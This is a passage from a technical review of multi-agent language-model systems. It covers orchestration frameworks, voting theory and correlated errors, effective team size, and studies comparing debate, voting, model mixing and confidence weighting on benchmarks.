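| Debate with a judge | A fixed order | The whole debate | The judge decides between the debaters | The judge's decision, after three passes at most |
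| LangGraph | The edges of the graph | Shared state, or a part of it | Whatever the developer programs | No work left, or 25 super-steps by default |
| Magentic-One | The orchestrator's choice | Facts, plan and other workers' summaries | The orchestrator directs the workers | The orchestrator's decision, or a limit on attempts or time |

### From open group chats to delegated work

Many newer frameworks have moved towards explicit workflows and delegated subtasks, partly because open conversations are hard to control. When Microsoft announced *AutoGen v0.4*, it acknowledged that users of the original version had struggled with limited tools for debugging and intervening, and had asked for more control. AutoGen's successor, Agent Framework, goes further by using a graph in which data moves along set edges and a step starts when its inputs are ready, according to Microsoft's migration guide.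 In February 2026, Microsoft described even group chat as something developers build from such a graph.

Another reason is the amount of text agents have to read. If ten workers each study 20,000 tokens of material and send back a 500-token report, the orchestrator reads 5,000 tokens of reports. If all the material went into a shared thread, every agent would have to read 200,000 tokens. An extra worker therefore adds much less reading than an extra participant in a group chat. LangChain's *Multi-agent* documentation similarly estimates that, for a question spanning several subjects, one agent that loads all the reference material uses about 15,000 tokens over three calls, while a router that passes the parts to separate agents uses about 9,000 over five.

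An agent that delegates work can keep control of the conversation or hand it over. In an example from OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* guide, a customer-service agent hands a billing question to a specialist, which then replies to the customer. A main agent can also call a specialist as a tool, for example to summarise a document, and remain responsible for the reply. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent where possible, because splitting the work too early adds prompts and approvals without necessarily improving the result.

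Anthropic gives similar advice. *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes single agents as sufficient for most business workflows. For teams that need several agents, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents. Each subagent handles one limited task in its own context and returns a summary. Anthropic bases this advice on what it has seen development teams do, not on a controlled comparison.

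According to the same guide, if a subagent checking security finds a flaw that matters to another reviewing the software's architecture, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass it on, and details often disappear in the summaries. Letting agents write to a shared store avoids this bottleneck, but two agents may then keep responding to each other's findings indefinitely, much like CAMEL's pairs thanking each other. Anthropic recommends a time limit, a rule that stops the work after several cycles without new findings, or an agent whose only job is to decide when the answer is good enough.

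## How much independent information each added agent brings

When several agents answer the same question, an extra agent is useful only if it is sometimes right where the others are wrong. Voting theory predicts how much extra agents help if they make mistakes independently. But language models often make the same mistakes, so a large group of agents can provide little more information than one or two independent ones.

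### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns an odd number of voters who each choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. If the chance is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

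When five answers are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, exactly four 25.9% and all five 7.8%. The majority is therefore right 68.3% of the time, which is the 68% given earlier. If each answer is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. With 25 answers, the majority is right 84.6% of the time when each answer is right 60% of the time, and 15.4% when each is right 40% of the time.

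With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with a minority of the votes, as in the treasure-chest example. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and the other 70% are split evenly among seven different mistakes. A large vote will pick the correct answer, because it leads each mistake by 30% to 10%. But if half of all answers make the same mistake, a large vote will pick that mistake. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a question as easy if the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer, and as hard if some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one.

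More votes raise accuracy on easy questions and lower it on hard ones, so on a benchmark that contains both, accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and agents are right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. One agent scores 70.0%, three votes score 72.4%, five score 72.2% and 25 score 66.2%. A few votes are enough to get nearly all the easy questions right, and after that extra votes mostly lower accuracy on the hard ones. With a very large number of votes, the score would be about 60%, ten points below a single agent.

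Chen and colleagues derive the condition for this pattern when there are two possible answers. Let *p*₁ be an agent's accuracy on easy questions and *p*₂ its accuracy on hard ones, and define

*t* = 1 + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)(½−*p*₂) / [*p*₁(1−*p*₁)(*p*₁−½)].

If *p*₁ + *p*₂ is above 1, accuracy rises and then falls when the share of easy questions is above 1 − 1/*t*, which is 40% in the example. With a smaller share, accuracy falls from the start. The printed theorem reverses this inequality, as a calculation with the numbers above confirms. In experiments with GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues saw voting accuracy rise and then fall on high-school physics questions from MMLU. GPT-3.5 is now old, but the argument applies to any model whose most common answer to some questions is wrong.

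### Correlated votes

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent voters. If agents tend to be right and wrong on the same questions, each one adds less. Let *p* be an agent's accuracy and *ρ* the correlation between any two agents' results, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The share of right votes in a team of *N* then has variance

*p*(1−*p*)(1 + (*N*−1)*ρ*)/*N*.

For independent agents, the variance would be *p*(1−*p*) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose votes would vary as much, which is the effective team size:

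*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N*−1)*ρ*).

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced this correction for surveys in 1965. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents provide as much information as 1.67 independent agents, and thirty provide as much as 1.94. The 25 extra agents add about a quarter of one independent agent, and adding more can never bring the total above two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would count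 as only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A user without the correct answers would not know which judge was best, so the panel still offers some protection against choosing a poor judge.

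Part of any such correlation arises because everyone tends to fail on difficult questions. To account for this, Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones at each of three difficulty levels. The simulated panel scored about 94%, compared with 72% for the real panel, and difficulty explained only 7% of that gap. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may miss questions that are hard only for language models.

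Two teams can have the same effective size but different voting accuracy. This happens with two imaginary teams whose agents are each right 60% of the time overall. In the copying team, all agents give one shared answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, with 60% accuracy on both halves. In the uneven team, agents always answer independently, but each is right 88% of the time on 60% of the questions and 18% of the time on the rest. The correlation is about 0.5 in both teams, so thirty agents count as about two. With a very large number of agents, the vote would be right on 80% of questions in the copying team but only 60% in the uneven team, the same as a single agent.

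### Debates with up to thirty agents

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how the effective size of a team changes as it grows. They named the effect after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose data on rope pulling, published in 1913, show people contributing less each as the group gets larger. Their law allows the correlation to fall with team size, as *ρ* = *cN*^(−*β*). Putting this into Kish's formula gives the share of the team that counts as independent:

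*R*(*N*) = *N*eff/*N* = 1 / (1 + *c*(*N*−1)*N*^(−*β*)).

The exponent *β* sorts teams into three regimes:

- If *β* is 0, correlation stays constant and the effective size levels off at 1/*c*. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this a hard ceiling.
- If *β* is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but ever more slowly, roughly as *N*^*β*/*c*.
- If *β* is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team.

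When *c* is 0.5, thirty agents provide as much information as 1.9 independent agents if *β* is 0, 4.2 if it is 0.25, and 20 if it is 1.

For their main results, Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated a team's effective size as 2^*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the team's final answers in bits. If all thirty agents agree, the effective size is 1, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is 2.

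The largest experiments used three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, in teams of one to thirty agents. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading everyone else's. The test sets were 724 difficult MMLU questions, 1,017 GSM-Hard problems and the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

Two control conditions let agents revise their answers without the other agents' arguments. In the self-revision condition, each agent received its own previous answer in place of the other agents' answers. In the irrelevant-text condition, agents received similarly long answers to different questions, so they had a second attempt and plenty of text but no useful information about the question.

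The table gives the results for thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The single-agent column is the accuracy of one first answer.

| Test set | Single agent | Debate | Self-revision | Effective size, debate | Effective size, self-revision | Effective size, irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 57.9% | 58.7% | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 26.4% | 28.2% | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |
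| GPQA Diamond | 30.3% | 31.8% | 31.3% | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |

On GSM-Hard, debate produced a hard ceiling (*β* = 0.01), while self-revision and irrelevant text gave *β* values of about 0.25. Agents converged on one or two answers when they read each other's, but kept producing many when they didn't. The same contrast appeared with Llama and Ministral. On the two multiple-choice sets, every condition produced a hard ceiling.

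The extra variety on GSM-Hard made little difference to accuracy. Self-revision scored 1.9 points higher than debate, with a 95% interval from 0.2 points lower to 3.9 points higher. On all three test sets, an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Debate could still modestly help or harm accuracy, particularly on GPQA, where the interval runs from 4.5 points in favour of debate to 3.5 points against.

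Both methods scored far higher than a single answer on GSM-Hard, so most of that gain did not depend on exchange between agents. Voting on the first answers did not produce it either, since accuracy without revision stayed flat from two agents to thirty. Part of the gain may come from an unusual prompt that had agents answer each arithmetic problem before writing out their reasoning. A second attempt could draw on that reasoning, so a model that reasoned before answering might have gained less.

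Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude from the irrelevant-text condition that debate helps because agents re-evaluate their answers, not because of what the other agents write. However, the match they report for that condition is in the variety of answers. The evidence on accuracy comes from the comparison with self-revision.

### Reading more peers or holding more rounds

Bertalanič and Fortuna also model how quickly a debate produces agreement. In each round, an agent outside the majority reads *k* peers, and each peer who holds the majority answer has a fixed chance *α* of converting it. Agents in the majority never switch. Once most agents agree, nearly all of those peers hold the majority answer, so a dissenter keeps its own answer through one round with probability (1−*α*)^*k*, and through *τ* rounds with probability (1−*α*)^(*kτ*). The number of peers and the number of rounds therefore affect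 agreement only through their product, so reading four peers for three rounds should produce the same agreement as reading two peers for six rounds.

Each agent also reads twelve answers under either option, but six rounds need twice as many revisions as three. If the rule holds, designers can get agents to agree with fewer revisions by showing each agent more answers per round.

The rule worked fairly well with ten Qwen agents on GSM-Hard. Their agreement, where 1 means complete consensus, was 0.48 to 0.54 when the product was 2 and 0.66 to 0.69 when it was 12. MMLU-Hard was a less informative test because agreement was close to 0.9 whatever the product. Some setups with the same product also differed there by as much as 0.13, mainly because those with a single round did not fit the rule.

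The rule does much worse when agents read all their peers and team size varies. On GPQA, in teams of five, where each agent read four peers, 52% of the agents that started outside the majority had joined it by the end. In teams of thirty, where each read 29, 55% had. If every peer had the same independent chance of converting a dissenter, the figure for teams of thirty would have been above 99%. Additional peers evidently have much less influence once an agent has read a few who say the same thing.

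The rule also predicts only agreement, and a team can agree on a wrong answer. In a separate model by Choi and colleagues, further rounds do not change an agent's expected accuracy.

### Does agreement mean redundancy?

The answer-based measure ignores whether the answers are right, which is a serious weakness. If thirty agents all solve an easy problem, their effective size is 1, the same as if they had all made the same mistake. A low effective size can therefore mean that the team is good at the task.

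This matters most for the stronger models. Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning answered 87.2% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly on its own, and five copies of it in a debate had an effective size of 1.02. Bertalanič and Fortuna take this to mean that stronger reasoning makes agents conform more. But agreement rose only from about 0.91 to 0.98 during the debate, so most of it was there beforehand. Because the model was so accurate, much of that agreement must have been on the right answer.

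Part of the hard ceiling also comes from the measurement, because any multiple-choice test limits the entropy of the answers. With four options, the entropy cannot exceed two bits, so the effective size cannot exceed 4, however many agents are added.

Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the analysis using whether each answer was right or wrong instead of the answer itself, and found hard ceilings in every case, including self-revision on GSM-Hard. This version has a similar problem because questions differ in difficulty, which creates a correlation that does not shrink as the team grows. The uneven team described earlier would therefore show a hard ceiling even though its members never influence one another.

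To separate agents' influence on each other from the effect of question difficulty, Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated each question's difficulty from the first answers. After accounting for difficulty, the correlation between agents on MMLU-Hard was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-revision and 0.04 after irrelevant text. Reading other agents' answers therefore makes agents more alike than difficulty alone explains. They could not do this analysis for GSM-Hard because the difficulty estimates were too noisy.

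The influence is clearest when the whole team is wrong. After debate, all thirty agents agreed on a wrong answer for 48% of GPQA questions, compared with 35% after self-revision and 11% after irrelevant text. Accuracy was about the same for debate and self-revision, but debate left fewer dissenting answers from which a user could tell that something might be wrong.

The law predicts the effective size of teams of copies well. Fitted to teams of two, three and five, it predicted the effective size of larger teams with average errors of 5.5% for Qwen, 5.8% for Ministral and 11.9% for Llama. Kish's formula with a constant correlation did nearly as well, with errors of 8.3%, 6.6% and 14.1%. The exponent therefore adds only a little, and it is most useful for free-form answers, where variety can keep growing.

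The evidence is more limited for the best current models, because almost all the team experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested debates with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and with Gemini Flash-Lite, Google's cheaper model, and both reached even fuller agreement than the smaller models. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, only as a single agent, because they had already predicted from their law that a team of copies would count as about one agent.

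### Mixing different models

If copies of one model share its mistakes, different models might correct each other. ReConcile, a 2023 system, had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss a question and then vote, with confident answers counting for more. Newer studies measure how much independence mixing models adds.

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran debates with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. At thirty agents, mixing models raised the effective size from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard and from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA. Mixing raised the ceiling but did not remove it, since *β* stayed at zero on all three test sets, although their abstract describes mixed teams as escaping the hard ceiling. The law's predictions for mixed teams were also poor, with an average error of 27%.

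The gain was small because different models still largely agreed. After debate on MMLU-Hard, agreement averaged 0.88 between agents with the same model and 0.83 between agents with different ones. In a team of thirty with ten copies of each model, every agent has nine teammates with the same model and twenty with a different one. Kish's formula gives this team an effective size of 30/(1 + 9×0.88 + 20×0.83), or about 1.2, compared with 1.1 if all pairs agreed at 0.88.

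More varied teams were not reliably more accurate. The thirty-agent mixed teams scored 44.5% on MMLU-Hard, 32.0% on GSM-Hard and 30.3% on GPQA. They scored lower than the Qwen teams on MMLU-Hard and GPQA, but the teams answered different selections of questions, so the scores are only a rough guide. Still, a weaker model's mistakes can easily hurt a team more than its independence helps.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same problem with much stronger models. Chen took 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had each of the 455 possible groups of three vote. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the vote scored ten points lower on average than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the average gap was two points.

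Mixing models did help when they were about equally accurate. Three different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models, making them equivalent to 1.6 independent voters, and 0.80 for the repeated answers, making them equivalent to 1.2. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. These models answered from their own knowledge, and mixing could matter more on web browsing, where agents can find different evidence.

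Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee independence. Among Kohli's nine judges, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective size from 2.18 to 1.93.

Even a clear fall in correlation may prevent few shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept a claim with probability

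*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% of the time if it is 0.26. Keeping the higher correlation but cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers the figure to 6.8%. A modest improvement in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than a considerable improvement in independence.

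Gorbett and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These results are based on internal activations, which do not always match what a model writes.

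### Different models and different personas

An easier way to vary a team is to tell copies of one model to adopt different personas, such as an expert mathematician and a careful logician. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested personas and different models separately, using teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the highest average accuracy that each type of team reached at any size.

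| Team | Best vote | Best debate |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Personas added about half a point to the scores of teams made of copies of one model, while mixing different models added about six. Adding personas to mixed teams raised scores by another five or six points. The scores for same-model teams are averages over the three models, so part of the advantage of mixed teams may come from their stronger members. Comparing mixed teams with copies of the best model would be a harder test.

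Yang and colleagues also report that two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7% in a vote, compared with 65.3% for sixteen copies without personas. But a vote between two agents can't correct a mistake. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a tie-break chooses one of their answers. With random tie-breaks, the expected score is the average of the two agents' scores. The voting result suggests that the two agents were better individually, perhaps because a team of two leaves out one of the three models. In a debate, where two agents can change each other's answers, the diverse pair scored 67.9% and the sixteen copies 65.5%.

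To explain the gains, Yang and colleagues propose a measure called the number of effective channels, *K**, which they can calculate without the correct answers. Another model converts each agent's full response into a vector, so that similar texts point in similar directions. They put the similarities between all pairs of responses into a matrix, scale its eigenvalues to add up to 1, and raise 2 to the power of their entropy. *K** is 1 if all responses point in the same direction and *N* if *N* responses are completely unrelated.

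Accuracy mostly rose with *K**, but a larger rise in *K** didn't always bring a larger gain in accuracy. In votes on ARC, a set of science questions, giving agents different personas raised *K** from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 points. Using different models raised *K** only to 1.25, but accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas changed how agents wrote more than which questions they got right, and *K** doesn't distinguish the two. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that *K** measures variety of meaning in general, including variety irrelevant to the task.

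Telling agents to argue can have similarly superficial effects. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had teams of two or three newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions with friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Agents said they strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet they ended with the option they had started with in at least 92% of cases, whatever the mix of models.

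In two-agent debates under hostile instructions, agents in mixed teams said they leaned towards disagreement in 44% of replies, compared with 12% for copies of one model. But across all two-agent debates, both groups rarely changed their chosen option, with mixed teams doing so in 4.8% of turns and copies in 4.1%. Stated disagreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that any of them is reconsidering. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment did not measure accuracy.

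### Questions that every model gets wrong

Voting can only select from the answers the agents give, so if every agent is wrong, no voting rule can find the right answer. Neither can a system that picks the most suitable model for each question. The share of questions that all models get wrong, which Chen calls the co-failure rate, therefore limits the accuracy of both methods. Debate can exceed that limit only if an agent reaches a correct answer that none of them gave at first.

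Chen measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 problems from MATH-500, all 67 models failed on 17 (5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%). Choosing the best model for each problem would therefore score 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. About a third of that model's mistakes were on problems that the other 66 models also got wrong.

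Some of these failures may be grading errors. The top score of 83.6% is low for models of this strength on MATH-500, so the answer-checking program may have rejected some correct answers. If the answer key for a problem were wrong, all 67 models would also appear to fail it.

Correlations between pairs of models do not reveal this ceiling. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to every pairwise correlation, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the observed rate. A few problems that every model fails hardly affect the correlation between two models, but they greatly affect how much a large team can gain. Estimating that gain requires counting the questions on which all the team's members fail.

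The format of the questions also changes the result. On 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, at least one of 52 models was always right. Chen then removed the options from some of the GPQA questions and had a panel of five models grade the free-form answers. All the models tested failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%), although at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will nearly always guess correctly, but a team has no way to identify which answer that was.

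## What repeated rounds do to agents' beliefs

Unlike a simple vote, a debate lets agents change their answers, so further rounds help if agents correct mistakes more often than they abandon right answers. Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model in which these two kinds of change cancel out on average. Later researchers have looked for conditions under which one outweighs the other.

### Beliefs as counts of answers

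In the model, an agent's belief consists of one positive weight for each possible answer. To reply, the agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights as its parameters, then draws one answer according to those probabilities. Overall, the chance of each answer is its share of the total weight. An agent with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, written (3, 2), is right 60% of the time.

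In each round, the agent reads its neighbours' latest answers and adds 1 to an answer's weight every time that answer appears. If *α* is the list of weights and *c* the list of counts, then

*α*(*i*,*t*) = *α*(*i*,*t*−1) + *c*(*i*,*t*).

Bayes' rule gives exactly this update if the agent treats every answer as an independent draw from the same unknown probabilities. The update does not depend on the arguments that come with the answers.

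Suppose the agent with weights (3, 2) reads one answer from a peer that is right 60% of the time. A right answer changes the weights to (4, 2), and a wrong one changes them to (3, 3). The agent's expected new belief in the correct answer is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

the same as before. A sequence with this property is a martingale: given everything that has happened so far, its expected next value equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, since it goes up and down but has no expected gain.

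The theorem extends this to any number of peers, under the symmetry condition that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. If an agent with total weight *S* and belief *p* reads *n* answers, on average *np* of them are right, so its expected new belief is (*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*), which is *p*. Copies of one model in an all-to-all debate meet the condition because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. An agent that rereads only its own last answer also meets it, so the theoretical model predicts no average gain from self-revision.

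When the symmetry condition fails, individual agents' beliefs can drift, but this is not enough to make a debate improve. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, three with a belief of 0.4 and one with 0.2. In the next round, the agent at 0.2 gains 0.05 on average and its two neighbours each lose 0.025, so the team's average does not change.

### Why the theorem does not settle the vote

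Agents' beliefs can change during a debate even when their expected belief stays constant. If five agents with weights (3, 2) all answer wrongly, each agent's belief in the correct answer falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and if all five answer correctly, it rises to 0.8. Because the agents' beliefs move together, their later errors are correlated, and the final vote can change even though each agent's expected accuracy does not.

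In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. In the model, that falls to 66.7% after one round and 66.2% after two. If the weights start at (2, 3), so that the wrong answer leads, the vote's accuracy rises from 31.7% to 33.3% and then 33.8%. The theorem covers only the beliefs of individual agents, although *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as proof that debate cannot beat a majority vote in expectation.

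Choi and colleagues also conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the gains from multi-agent debate. Their theorem about voting offers little support for this in small teams, because it applies only when the number of agents exceeds *K*/Δ², where *K* is the number of possible answers and Δ is the lead of the correct answer over the next most likely one. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that means more than 100 agents, so the case for voting among five agents rests on their experiments.

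### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Each of these experiments used five copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The questions were 100 arithmetic problems, 300 problems from GSM8K, 272 professional medicine and 126 formal logic questions from MMLU, and 300 questions each from HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF. For HellaSwag, agents chose the most plausible continuation of a text, and for HH-RLHF, they chose which of two samples was more helpful or less harmful. Agents answered independently, debated for two, three or five further rounds, and then voted.

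A single answer averaged 72.0% with Qwen and 62.0% with Llama. Voting on the five independent answers raised this to 76.9% and 72.4%, higher than any form of debate:

| Topology | Qwen, 2 rounds | Qwen, 3 | Qwen, 5 | Llama, 2 rounds | Llama, 3 | Llama, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Sparse | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
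| Central | 65.5% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 60.5% | 56.7% |

With Qwen, the whole gap between voting and the two-round all-to-all debate comes from the arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Llama's results favour voting more clearly, since voting still led by 2.5 points without the arithmetic problems.

Choi and colleagues tested the martingale directly by tracking the five agents' average accuracy before any vote. Between the first and fifth rounds, Qwen's average stayed at 80.2% on medicine, fell from 79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA. But on formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks more like downward drift than random movement.

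The published series starts after the first exchange, so it omits the largest change. Qwen's accuracy fell from 81.4% for independent answers to an average of 54.0% after one exchange on arithmetic, and from 87.1% to 77.4% on GSM8K. Persuasion by wrong answers may not be the main reason. After a second exchange, the agents averaged 48.8% on arithmetic, but their vote was right on 76% of the problems, which suggests that many agents failed separately rather than agreeing on a wrong answer. Some may have reached the 512-token limit or failed to give an answer in the required format.

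The way answers are extracted can reverse the ranking of debate and voting. On GSM8K, with the extraction method Du and colleagues used in their original debate study, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some earlier reports of debate beating voting may therefore come from misread answers.

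The gap between debate and voting was smaller with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, all-to-all debate scored within a point of voting on both benchmarks tested, and with three GPT-4 agents it scored within 1.6 points on all four. Giving the smaller Qwen agents professional personas helped debate on the medical questions, where it scored 84.2% after two rounds, compared with 82.4% for voting. On GSM8K, debate with personas scored 13 points lower than voting.

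### Protecting correct answers

If corrections and losses cancel out, preventing the losses should raise accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested this with an "oracle" version of debate, in which any agent that gives the correct answer keeps it in all later rounds. In five-round all-to-all debates with Qwen, this raised average accuracy from about 71% to 82.9%. The method requires knowing the correct answer. It also locks in lucky answers, because an agent that tries again in every round needs to be right only once.

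Two other versions use the majority answer in place of the correct one. In the Conformist version, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In the Follower version, each agent adopts the previous majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise generates a new one. Both versions mainly preserve the answer that a vote would have chosen. After five rounds, they averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, respectively. Both did better than ordinary debate but worse than voting without debate, which scored 76.9%.

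### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite theoretical conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a debate is more likely to end with the right answer than a vote on the agents' first replies.

Agents in their model do more than count answers. Each agent considers several "latent concepts", or ways of understanding the question, and judges how well every reply fits each of them. After reading replies *z*₁ to *z*ₙ to question *x*, its belief in concept *θ* is

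*P*(*θ* | *x*, *z*) ∝ *P*(*θ*) *P*(*x* | *θ*) *P*(*z*₁ | *θ*) × … × *P*(*z*ₙ | *θ*).

One good argument can outweigh several poor ones. Suppose an agent initially gives equal odds to the right reading of a question and a wrong one. It reads two replies that each favour the wrong reading by 1.5 to 1 and a third that favours the right reading by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 4/(1.5 × 1.5), or about 1.8 to 1 in favour of the right reading, although a majority vote of the three replies would have chosen the wrong one.

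The theorem assumes that the right concept fits the question better than any other and makes correct answers more likely. It also assumes that replies are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one of the first replies fits the right concept better than any other, which gives the debate a correct "seed".

A seed doesn't guarantee success. If the third reply in the example had favoured the right reading by only 2 to 1, the wrong reading would have stayed ahead. The independence assumption is also doubtful, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because agents may copy one another or share strong biases. After the first exchange, each reply partly repeats evidence that the other agents have already counted.

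The experiments used seven copies of a model and up to ten rounds, mostly on tasks where the agents judge other answers. Debate beat a vote among the seven copies in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one, but most of the differences were smaller than the reported uncertainty. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six datasets, with its largest gain on LLMBar, from 77.8% to 81.8%. But Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench, so the theorem's assumptions evidently do not hold for every model and task.

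The gains from later rounds were small. Hu and colleagues used a rule that ends debate once the distribution of the number of correct agents has barely changed for two rounds in a row. Debates ended after two to eight rounds under this rule, and continuing to ten would have added about one point at most. Applying the rule requires knowing the correct answers, so a developer would have to use questions with known answers to choose the stopping point in advance.

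### Whether correct arguments carry more weight

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible. They say debate neither helps nor hurts when agents are symmetric, but helps when there is a correct initial answer to amplify.

In the neutral model, too, most debates include at least one agent that starts with the right answer. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, this happens in 99% of debates, yet the expected belief does not rise. The two models differ in how much weight an agent gives a correct answer when it reads one. Choi and colleagues give it the same weight as a wrong answer, while Hu and colleagues let it count for more because its reasoning fits the question better.

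In the earlier example, if a right answer adds 2 to an agent's weights and a wrong answer adds 1, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.63 after one round. If wrong answers add 2 and right ones add 1, it falls to 0.57. Bertalanič and Fortuna's rule that agreement depends on the number of peers multiplied by the number of rounds describes how quickly agents converge, but not whether they move toward the right answer, which depends on how well a particular model can tell good reasoning from bad on a particular task.

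Several 2026 studies try to create upward drift by making correct answers more influential. They mostly use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current ones.

### Weighing answers by confidence

Agents can state how confident they are in their answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that if agents weight each answer by its stated confidence, and more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round. This makes the belief a submartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never below its current value.

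Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train them to report their confidence more accurately. Each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The training rewarded correct answers, high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. The training debates included the other agents' confidence scores, so agents could also learn how much weight to give those scores.

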